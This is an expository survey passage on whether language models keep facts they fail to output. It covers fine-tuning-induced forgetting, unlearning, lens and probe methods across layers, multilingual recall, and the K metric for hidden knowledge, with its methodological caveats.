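A more recent experiment separates the effect of the number of new facts from the effect of their similarity to old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a generative model, up to a million invented facts about which country a location is in. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points from its peak. With codes, it fell by 0 to 4 points for every number of new facts tested.

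If the model had simply run out of room, a million codes should have done about as much damage as a million names. Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of memory. Suppose training teaches that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a$. The score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ then changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the vectors that represent the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions of the answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. The vector for a random code has little in common with the vector for Milan, so the push is small.

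They also tested mixtures, made by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of a code. At 10,000 facts, forgetting rose with the names' similarity to real cities, from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures and 10.3 for realistic names. This is good evidence that a simple lack of room doesn't cause the forgetting in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it doesn't rule out that cause in BERT-base, which is less than a tenth that size.

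Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy at the output, so their "forgetting" could include facts that are still readable inside the model, as they acknowledge. They found that the hidden states of old subjects at layer 14 drifted by about 11% with realistic names and 5% with codes, but a hidden state can drift and still contain the answer.

### Whether the facts survive inside current models

A wrong answer after fine-tuning can have superficial causes. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterward, and found that most of the failures were mismatches of format or length, not wrong names. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that undoing some of the weight changes can improve a fine-tuned LLaMA model's answers, which suggests that at least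 some of the missing knowledge was still in the weights.

The nearest modern equivalent of Wallat's layer-by-layer test comes from research on unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate output head on each layer of several unlearned models. Three of these were versions of LLaMA 2 7B, each trained with a different method to forget news articles. One question about the articles was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The three versions answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but in each of them the head at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

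Before unlearning, the model scored 63.7 on factual questions about the articles, measured by how many of the answer's key words it produced. Five existing unlearning methods lowered the score to between 38.7 and 53.4. For all five, heads on the last few layers scored higher than the output, so in this report's terms some of these facts were lost but not forgotten.

The layer scores need some caution because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the heads on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the rest, which leaves only 20 test questions for the news facts. The training questions could also teach a head something about the articles. This risk is smaller for Wallat's heads, which were trained on general Wikipedia text. Running the same procedure on a model that never saw the articles would show how much the heads contribute to the scores. Unlearning trains a model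 to withhold particular answers, so it may hide facts more often than ordinary fine-tuning does.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary fine-tuning on new facts and edited the weights to test whether old facts survived. They took facts that OLMo 2 1B answered correctly, then trained the model on documents about invented people. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then recovered as training continued, and later declined slowly. The training documents never repeated the old facts, so those the model could recall again must have survived the collapse.

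They attribute the collapse to early fine-tuning moving the hidden states of all facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Suppose "Boston" leads the other old answers by 3 points, and the shift adds 4 points to every new answer. A new answer that was tied with the other old answers now beats "Boston" by 1 point, although "Boston" still leads the other old answers. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the average change in the scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

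In OLMo 2, Palit and colleagues removed the direction that accounts for most of the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This largely reversed the collapse in recall of old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also worked after training on real products and their manufacturers, where recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the model produces the answers itself, without a trained head that could have supplied them. However, the result comes from a single pretrained model of modest size, and the edit also reduced recall of the new facts.

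The length of fine-tuning also seems to matter. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model all but stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about 100. Before they deteriorated, a little French training restored the language immediately, but afterwards the model relearned it much less easily. In matching experiments on an artificial grammar, the time until the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. Neither experiment tested facts, but if facts behave similarly, a model fine-tuned briefly would still represent most of the facts it no longer outputs, and one fine-tuned for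 long would have more facts whose representations had also deteriorated.

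## Following the correct answer through a generative model

Generative models also get facts wrong without any fine-tuning, and sometimes an earlier layer seems to have had the right answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers follow the correct word from layer to layer:

1. Ask the model factual questions in a format that makes its reply start with the answer.
2. Keep the questions it gets wrong.
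3. Apply a lens to the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, after each layer, and record the rank of the correct answer's first token.
4. Count the failures in which that token reached rank $k$ or better before the last layer.

If $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the rank of the correct first token for question $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $F$ is the set of failed questions, the result is

$$\frac{\big|\{\, i \in F : \min_{\ell < L} r_i^{(\ell)} \le k \,\}\big|}{|F|}$$

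With $k = 1$, this counts lost facts, judged only by the first token. The denominator is the number of failures, whereas the BERT percentages used the pooled total or the last layer's score as the denominator.

A low rank at some layer is weak evidence that the answer is absent there. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, notes that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

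### Choosing the rank threshold

Suppose a model with 32 layers fails four questions, and the correct first token has these ranks:

| Question | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 300 | 45 | 9 | 30 |
| D | 2,500 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,200 |

With a threshold of 1, only question A counts. A threshold of 5 adds B, and a threshold of 10 adds C. The share of failures with a "high-ranking" answer therefore rises from 25% to 75% without any change in the model.

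Much of that increase does not reflect lost knowledge. Question A's answer is in the top five at layer 28, but it is still in the top five at the output. If a fact counts as lost only when it is inside the threshold at an earlier layer and outside it at the output, each of the three thresholds gives 25%, but the lost fact belongs to a different question each time. Researchers who use a loose threshold should therefore apply it at both the earlier layer and the output.

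*Density Field State Space Models* (2026), a small study of Mamba-2 (a generative model that is not a transformer), found that the correct answer for capital cities settled between third and fifth place and never reached first. These answers would count as having ranked high under a threshold of 5 but not under a threshold of 1.

### Readable failures in thirteen models

Ruscio and Thompson provide the closest current counterpart to the BERT count. They tested eight LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions about subjects of varying fame. They then repeated the study on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first eight models gave fully correct answers to between 14% and 28% of the questions.

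A question counts as a failure if the model's output ranks another token containing a letter or digit above the first token of the expected answer. In 14 to 24 of the failures in each of the eight models, the model's answer began with the first token of another accepted name, so a few failures may not be errors.

Ruscio and Thompson don't require the correct token to rank first in the whole vocabulary. They compare it with decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same relation type. For a birthplace question the decoys are other birthplaces, so a layer that only indicates "a city comes next" doesn't pass. With $s_\ell(v)$ as the score of token $v$ at layer $\ell$, a correct token $a$ is readable if

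$$\max_{\ell \in B} s_\ell(a) \;>\; \max_{d \in D}\, \max_{\ell \in B} s_\ell(d)$$

where $D$ is the set of decoys and $B$ contains the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the model. In a model with 32 layers, those are layers 13 to 28.

This test is easier to pass than the one for a lost fact, because the correct token only has to beat the decoys. But it is also stricter, because it compares scores across layers. Suppose the correct city scores 12 at layer 18, where the best decoy scores 10, and a decoy reaches 15 at layer 26. The failure doesn't count as readable, even though the correct city led at layer 18, because 15 is more than 12. A count of lost facts is meant to include such cases, so the share of readable failures could be higher or lower than the share of lost facts.

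They scored the tokens with the logit lens, with their variant of the tuned lens, and with a trained probe. The probe reduces the hidden state and the candidate token's vector to 128 numbers each and measures how well they match. It learned from separate questions with known answers. As a control, they trained the same probe with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as correct. These are the shares of failures that each method found readable, in percent:

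| Model | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Probe | All three agree | Probe with random labels | Number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 42.5 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 358 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 38.5 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 423 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 41.5 | 41.8 | 27.2 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 383 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct | 39.3 | 37.3 | 27.8 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 399 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 33.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 409 |
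| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 37.8 | 25.6 | 30.3 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 426 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.2 | 25.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 | 14.9 | 403 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.7 | 38.5 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 369 |

The choice of lens can matter a lot. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the tuned lens finds 1.5 times as many readable failures as the logit lens, while on LLaMA 3.2 3B the two find about the same number. Across the eight models, both lenses flag only 36% to 59% of the failures that at least one of them flags.

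The control probe, trained on random labels, learned nothing useful but still flags 10% to 15% of failures, a third to a half of what the real probe flags. The real probe flags 14 to 21 percentage points more than the control in every model, so it does find something. But part of that lead could come from answer frequencies, because only a probe trained on real answers can learn which answers are common.

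The two lenses have no matching control, although they can also be biased towards common answers. Shuffling the answers within each relation type, as with BERT's heads, would test both the probe and the lenses.

The Qwen3 results are similar, with 27% to 33% of failures readable under the logit lens. This share shows no clear trend with model size up to 14 billion parameters.

### Editing and transplanting hidden states

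Ruscio and Thompson also tested what it takes to make the correct first token win. They took the normalised last hidden state $h$ and changed it to

$$h' = h + (T - u \cdot h)\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction in which the output head reads the correct token, scaled to length one, and $T$ is the median value of $u \cdot h$ when the model answers correctly. In other words, they gave the correct token as much support as it typically has in a success.

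Increasing support for the correct token put it first in 83% to 92% of failures in the original eight models. A random change of the same size put it first in at most 0.6% of failures, and adjusting the winning wrong token's support to its usual level in successes did so in 3% to 8%. In the Qwen3 models, increasing support for the correct token put it first in 47% of failures for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

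These high rates don't show that the models knew the answers, because the edit needs the answer key and can push the output towards a word that no layer ever favoured. In fact, when Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures in which the correct token trailed by about the same margin, the edit recovered the readable ones less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points under the logit lens.

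Stronger competing tokens might explain this. Suppose the correct token scores 6 against a competitor's 10 in a readable failure, and 3 against 7 in an unreadable one. The correct token trails by 4 points in both cases, but raising its score to 9 would fix only the unreadable failure. In the Qwen3 models, the correct token did start with more support in readable failures, but the competing tokens did not have measurably more support, so the explanation remains unproven.

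Complete answers were much rarer: the edit produced a fully correct one in only 31% to 38% of failures in the eight models.

Word frequency was another possible cause of the failures. The final hidden state, averaged over all the questions, favours the wrong token over the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures, and this preference is correlated with how common the tokens are. But removing the direction associated with frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of failures, barely more than removing a random direction, so a preference for common words evidently doesn't explain most of them.

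The transplants are more informative about what the models know. For 18 to 45 questions per model, the model answered correctly with one prompt format but not with another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". Ruscio and Thompson copied the hidden state at the last position, three quarters of the way through the network, from the successful run into the failing one. The model then produced the correct token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question.

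So the same late layers produce the right token when they receive a better input, and in these cases much of the failure happens before those layers. Copying only the outputs of the late feed-forward blocks also worked in 50% to 90% of cases, while late attention had a less consistent effect. The samples are small, and Ruscio and Thompson did not select these questions by whether the answer was readable at an earlier layer, so the result may not apply to failures in which an earlier layer clearly favoured the answer.

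They also took readable failures and removed the correct token's direction at the layer where its logit lens signal was strongest. At the output, the correct token fell a further 1.4 to 3.5 points behind its rival, while removing a random direction changed the gap by less than 0.1. They call these figures for the eight models provisional because of a flaw in how they matched records, but the Qwen3 runs, which didn't have that flaw, gave 1.6 to 3.8. This confirms that the signal at that layer affects the output. It doesn't show that later layers use the signal, because each layer adds to the hidden state, and whatever is in the sum at layer 20 reaches the output head unless something cancels it.

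### Early guesses

A correct prediction read from an early layer may only be a common word that happens to be right. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions on Wikipedia text through four generative models. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

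The logit lens shows nearly the opposite, with tokens from outside the thousand most frequent dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early hidden states. That explanation is consistent with its other problems in those layers.

They interpret the tuned lens results as the model guessing from word frequencies before it has taken in the context. But "the" could also rank first at a layer because the lens can't read much there. A tuned lens learns to match the model's final probabilities, so when a hidden state reveals little about the next word, the lens does best by outputting the average of those probabilities, which has words like "the" at the top.

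Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias by retraining it with the weight of "the" cut to a thousandth, and "the" was still the second most common top word in the early layers. The frequency of "the" in training is therefore unlikely to have caused the pattern, but the result doesn't show whether the model is guessing or the early layers contain little readable information. In either case, an early "the" is no evidence of factual knowledge, and even a top word like "London" may be only weak evidence in those layers.

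The problem is worse when there are only a few possible answers. When Pythia 6.9B classified reviews as positive or negative, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer. If "positive" led on every review, each positive review that the model finally labeled negative would count as lost knowledge, even though the earlier layers favored "positive" regardless of the review's content.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the four option letters reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the models' layers, and the models selected one of them in later layers. From then on, the correct letter is in the top four whether or not the model has learned the answer, so a threshold of 4 or 5 is useless.

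*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four option tokens at each layer and reports the share of questions on which the correct one ranks first. This is reasonable for comparing the accuracy of single layers, but it could be misleading to pool the layers by counting a question as correct if the right option ranks first at any of them. A model that always ranked A first at layer 12, B at layer 16, C at layer 20 and D at layer 24 would score 100% regardless of the question.

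### Correct and incorrect recall

Gupta and colleagues also traced facts from MQuAKE, a set of about 9,200, and looked first at answers that the models got right. One-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in LLaMA 3 8B. For longer answers, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 25 in both models. Later tokens did so at earlier layers. In three-token answers from Pythia, the first, second and third tokens reached the top at about layers 27, 20 and 12. This makes sense because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

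If the timing is similar for failed answers, the first token of a long answer has only about seven layers in which it could become the top prediction and then lose that position. One-token answers have more layers in which this can happen, so the number of losses a test finds could depend on its mix of answer lengths.

For wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues first had to establish that the model was stating a fact. After "The capital of USA is", a model might continue with "New York", which is a wrong fact, or with "the best city in the world", which isn't an attempt at an answer. They used Gemini 2.5 to distinguish the two and mark where each wrong answer ended. Long wrong answers no longer needed more layers than one-token wrong answers, and the researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort.

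But they traced only the wrong token that the model produced, not the correct one. Their comparison therefore shows when "New York" took the lead, but not whether "Washington" had ever been ahead. Researchers have to plot both tokens to detect a lost fact.

### Attributes that nobody asked for

A drop in a probe's score over the late layers can look like a loss even when the model gives the right answer. Lei and Cooper (2025) studied this with the chemical elements in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (also known as *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs*). They gave LLaMA models prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is" for 50 elements, in eleven wordings. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states at the last position to predict the element's group (its column in the periodic table).

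In the early and intermediate layers, the probes did about as well on prompts that asked for the atomic number as on prompts that asked for the group. In the later layers, they did much worse on the prompts about atomic number. The models had apparently retrieved the group along with the atomic number and then stopped representing it in an easily readable form.

Dropping a related attribute is different from losing an answer. If the prompt asks for magnesium's atomic number and the model outputs 12, it has answered correctly, and the question didn't require knowing that magnesium is in group 2. A fact counts as lost only if the model answers the tester's question incorrectly. A model that kept every related attribute equally prominent until the last layer might do worse, because the 2 could compete with the 12.

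The late drop could reflect a change in how the model represents the group rather than a loss of that information. Only magnesium has the atomic number 12, so a hidden state that represents 12 also determines the group. But a linear probe can't easily compute the group from the atomic number, because group numbers rise to 18 along each row of the periodic table and then start again at 1.

Lei and Cooper also compared two ways of asking for an element's group. The answer is the next token after "The group of Mg is", but the model usually begins its reply to "What is the group of Mg?" with a word like "The". In the later layers, the probes did much worse on the second kind of prompt, especially in smaller models. Here the tester did ask for the attribute, but the model can still produce it a few tokens later, so the drop reflects a delay. If a tester measured lost facts at the wrong token position,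 the count would include many such cases.

When a probe is trained on data like this, all eleven prompts about an element should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can, for example, learn magnesium's group number from the training prompts and repeat it for the test prompts about magnesium.

### Right in English, wrong in the output language

Multilingual models show more clearly how a correct answer can be lost before the output. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested LLaMA 3.2 3B on 2,862 parallel facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model was right 21.3% of the time. When it was right, the logit lens typically showed the English answer rising first and leading at about layer 21, before the word in the target language overtook it in the last few layers.

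In 21.7% of the errors, the English answer ranked first at about layer 21, but the correct word in the target language never ranked first. In the other 78.3%, neither word ranked first, so in most failures the lens provides no evidence that the model had found the answer.

Researchers have to count the answer in either language at every layer. If they follow only the Japanese word, the first group looks like missing knowledge, because that word never leads. Following only the English word makes every correct Japanese answer look like a loss, because the English word leads until the Japanese word overtakes it.

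Poor vocabulary is part of the problem. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answer and asked it to translate, it was right only 56.1% of the time. But they also found that the model translated differently during recall. Both tasks relied on feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 27, but the activity in those blocks had an average cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two tasks, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

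They then tried to shift recall towards the pattern used for translation. They averaged the hidden states over many translation prompts and over many recall prompts, and added the difference at layer 21:

$$h' = h + \big(\bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}\big)$$

Adding the vector raised the share of correct English answers that the model turned into correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%, with the largest gains in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to any particular one. The improvement is therefore evidence that the model could have used the English answer in many of these failures, and much better evidence than an improvement from an edit that uses the answer key.

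Lu and colleagues also tried to help the model find the English answer in the first place. At layer 16, the word for the relation (such as "religion") ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. To strengthen this step, they derived a second vector from prompts with worked examples. The two vectors together raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

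*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes the same kind of failure. The correct answer ranks well in the middle layers, often first in English, but a wrong word in the target language overtakes it as the model switches language in the final layers. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports a related pattern in single-word translation, where intermediate layers often contain a correct equivalent in a third language. Its word lists accept an average of 6 to 13 equivalents per language, so many more words count as correct than in a test with one expected word.

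### Comparing the sizes

Expressing BERT's losses as a share of its wrong answers puts them on the same scale. On T-REx, for example, BERT loses 5 of every 100 facts and its last layer gets 71 wrong, so the share is 7%.

| Study | Model | What counts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | BERT-base | Correct word ranks first at an earlier layer, by trained heads | 6–8% |
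| Ruscio and Thompson | Eight models, 1B to 8B | Correct token beats decoys, by logit lens | 23–42% |
| Ruscio and Thompson | The same eight | Correct token beats decoys, by tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Ruscio and Thompson | The same eight | Correct token beats decoys, by trained probe | 27–31% |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaMA 3.2 3B | English answer ranks first near layer 21, but the target word never does | 21.7% |

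Generative models appear to lose three to six times as many of their failed answers as BERT, but the difference in tests alone could account for the gap, because beating a set of decoys is much easier than beating 30,000 words. Two of the studies tested LLaMA 3.2 3B with the logit lens, and their figures for it are 41.8% and 21.7%.

The share of failures in which an earlier layer had the right answer also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model fails 400 questions and an earlier layer had the right answer to 80 of them, or 20%. Adding 400 questions about people so obscure that the model never learned about them would cut the share to 10%, even though the number of lost answers would still be 80. PopQA and LAMA differ in this way, and a test in Japanese adds vocabulary failures that an English test doesn't have.

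Averaging these figures would therefore not give a meaningful estimate. A proper comparison would apply every criterion, including the strict one from the BERT studies, to the same set of failures from one model. The BERT criterion requires the correct token to rank first in the whole vocabulary.

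## Ranking candidate answers from hidden states

A lens shows which word scores highest at each layer. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap between a model's hidden states and its output differently. They collected many candidate answers to each question, scored each one with several methods, and checked how well each method ranked the correct answers above the wrong ones. One method was their correctness probe, which reads hidden states, and the others used only output probabilities.

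### K and K*

Their measure, K, is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, a scoring method $S$ gets

$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

where each term is 1 if the correct answer scores strictly higher and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as a failure. K* is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5 on average, but with many candidates they would rarely give a K* of 1.

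The correct set contains every accepted wording, so K* is 1 only if both "NYC" and "New York City" score higher than every wrong answer. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the study used one phrasing to save computing time.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a scorer that uses its hidden states reaches a higher average K than any scorer limited to its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every output scorer, so Gekhman and colleagues tried three. The first is the probability the model assigns to the candidate answer given the question, and the second is the same probability corrected for length. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether a proposed answer to the question was correct and took the probability of "correct" relative to "incorrect".

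The Volvo B58 question has two correct candidates ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. These are the pairs that each method ranks correctly for Gemma 2 9B:

| Scoring method | Wrong answers that "Volvo Buses" beats | Wrong answers that "Volvo" beats | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | None | BMW Group, BMW engines, Stellantis | 3/8 |
| Output probability, corrected for length | None | BMW engines, Stellantis | 2/8 |
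| P(True) | BMW, BMW engines, Stellantis | BMW engines, Stellantis | 5/8 |
| Correctness probe | All four | All four | 8/8 |

P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980, so it fails to rank that pair correctly. It gives four of the six candidates more than 0.9, so the model would accept either BMW or Volvo if someone proposed it. The probe gets a K* of 1, but it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group".

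### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relation types: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. The researchers left out types with few possible answers, such as professions, because a model can guess the answer. They also left out types such as birthplace, because both a city and a country could be right.

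For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, generated by always picking the most probable next token, and sampled 1,000 more. The model did not produce the dataset's true answer on 64% of questions, so they added it. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, since these have no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to rank. They chose the probe's layer using about 200 separate questions.

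Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, graded the answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it missed almost no correct answers, while a simple text match would have missed 60% to 81% of them. For manufacturers, though, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A single grading error can switch K* between 0 and 1, so Gekhman and colleagues treat K as the main measure.

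The probe had a higher average K than the best output score in all twelve combinations of model and relation type, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, if the best output score had a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7.

The choice of candidates puts plain output probability at a disadvantage. The wrong candidates are answers sampled from the model, while the true answer often had to be added by hand because the model rarely gives it. On such questions, output probability will usually rank the true answer near the bottom and get a K close to 0. A scorer that ranked the candidates at random would average 0.5, so it could beat output probability on these questions.

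This matters less for the published gap, which compares the probe with the best output score. That score was P(True) in all twelve combinations, and P(True) was not used directly to choose the candidates. Comparing against the best score also explains why Llama's gap is small. Llama's P(True) ranks answers comparatively well, while the probe's lead over the other two scores is much larger.

### Answers that the model never gave

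On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also counted the cases in which no correct answer came up in any wording and the true answer had an output probability below 1%. These made up 7.2% of questions.

Chance explains very little of this. The grading counts for the spouse questions imply roughly 200 distinct wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would put the true answer first about once in 200 tries (more often on questions with few distinct answers). The probe also doesn't seem to have merely learned which answers are probable. If it had, it would put answers that the model never gives near the bottom of the ranking.

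They then used the scores to choose one answer per question. These are the resulting accuracies in percent:

| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest output probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
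| Highest probe score, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer is 2.5 points more accurate than using the greedy answer and 1.4 points more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest output probability. These gains are modest next to a 40% gap in K. Gemma has the largest gap in K and the smallest gain in accuracy, which is possible because K counts every correctly ranked pair, while accuracy depends only on the top-ranked candidate. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest of the output scores, so some of the probe's gain might be achievable without hidden states.

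The 32.0% shows how often the probe would pick the true answer if the model could be made to propose it. No one could reach that accuracy in practice, because adding the true answer requires the answer key. The last row shows a different failure, where the probe preferred a wrong answer even though a correct one was among the samples. This happened on about 20% of questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

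### Recognising an answer and producing one

The experiment compares two different tasks, so the 40% does not by itself show a loss between an intermediate layer and the last one. Output probability measures how readily the model produces an answer from the question alone, while the probe and P(True) measure whether it can identify a supplied answer as correct. Gekhman and colleagues compare this difference to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't recall a name but recognise it at once.

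The Volvo example separates the two parts of the gap. Going from output probability to P(True) raises K from 3/8 to 5/8. Both scores come from the last layer, so this part is purely a difference between producing and recognising, and no access to hidden states is needed to find it. Only the step from 5/8 to 8/8 depends on the probe. (The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain that step, since in early experiments the probe did about as well on the hidden states from the verification prompt.)

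Even that step need not involve a loss between layers, because the probe's best layer could have been the last one.

### What else the probe could be detecting

The probe might have learned facts from its training questions, so Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For the spouse questions, they also ensured that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round, because a probe that has learned that A is married to B has also learned that B is married to A.

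Another possibility is the shortcut already mentioned, in which the probe detects only which questions the model can answer. Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 easy questions right and 1 of 10 hard ones. A probe could score every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1 without using any information about the answers themselves. Its AUC would still be 0.90. Here, AUC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, pooled across questions, in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counted as half.

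Probes on a model's hidden states can predict better than chance whether it will answer a question correctly, before it generates any of the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a probe that used only the end of the question reached an AUC of 0.76 for Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA. *No Answer Needed* (2025) also predicts answer accuracy from the question alone, using linear probes.

K rules out this shortcut because it compares only answers to the same question. In the example above, all candidates for a question would tie and K would be 0. This is the strongest safeguard in the study and the main reason to prefer K to the AUC figures that most papers on correctness probes report.

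However, K doesn't rule out that a probe relies on features of the candidate alone. The true answer to "Who is the author of this book?" is a real author, while some of the 200 wrong candidates may be names the model made up. A probe that simply gave higher scores to names of real authors would rank the true answer high without linking it to the book.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured such an effect in a different task, in which Qwen3 0.6B had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.962. Without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817. When the wrong conclusions used the same words as the right ones with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

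The equivalent test for facts would be to score the candidates without the question, or to add real authors from other questions as decoys. If the true answer still ranked first among 50 real authors, the probe would have to be using information about the book.

Surface clues can also outperform a probe. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as hidden states did or better, because the models often failed by writing fragments. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Know More Than They Say* that small LLaMA models scored below 0.2 out of 1 when asked to find parallel passages in sermons, while a probe scored 0.93. But ranking the passages by their distance from the first passage scored 0.98. Names of people and companies offer fewer such clues than whole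 sentences, which favours Gekhman's design, though a baseline of visible features would be easy to add.

### Probes on new kinds of questions

A probe that detects correctness in general should work on questions unlike those in its training data. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested this with four Mistral and Llama models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews.

The probes did well within a single dataset. On TriviaQA, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best output score. The researchers then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most results were better than chance, but they were rarely better than the lowest logit (the raw output score before the softmax) among the answer's tokens, a score that needs no training.

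Even "better than chance" is generous. If a probe had an AUC of 0.4 on a new dataset, meaning it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones, the researchers counted it as 0.6 because they reasoned that the signal was present but reversed. Someone who used the probe without knowing about the reversal would do worse than guessing.

Probes did carry over between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts for trivia and for questions about film roles. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness, each tied to a kind of task. Gekhman's probe was trained and tested on the same four relation types, so its success is not evidence that it would work on other types, such as birthplaces.

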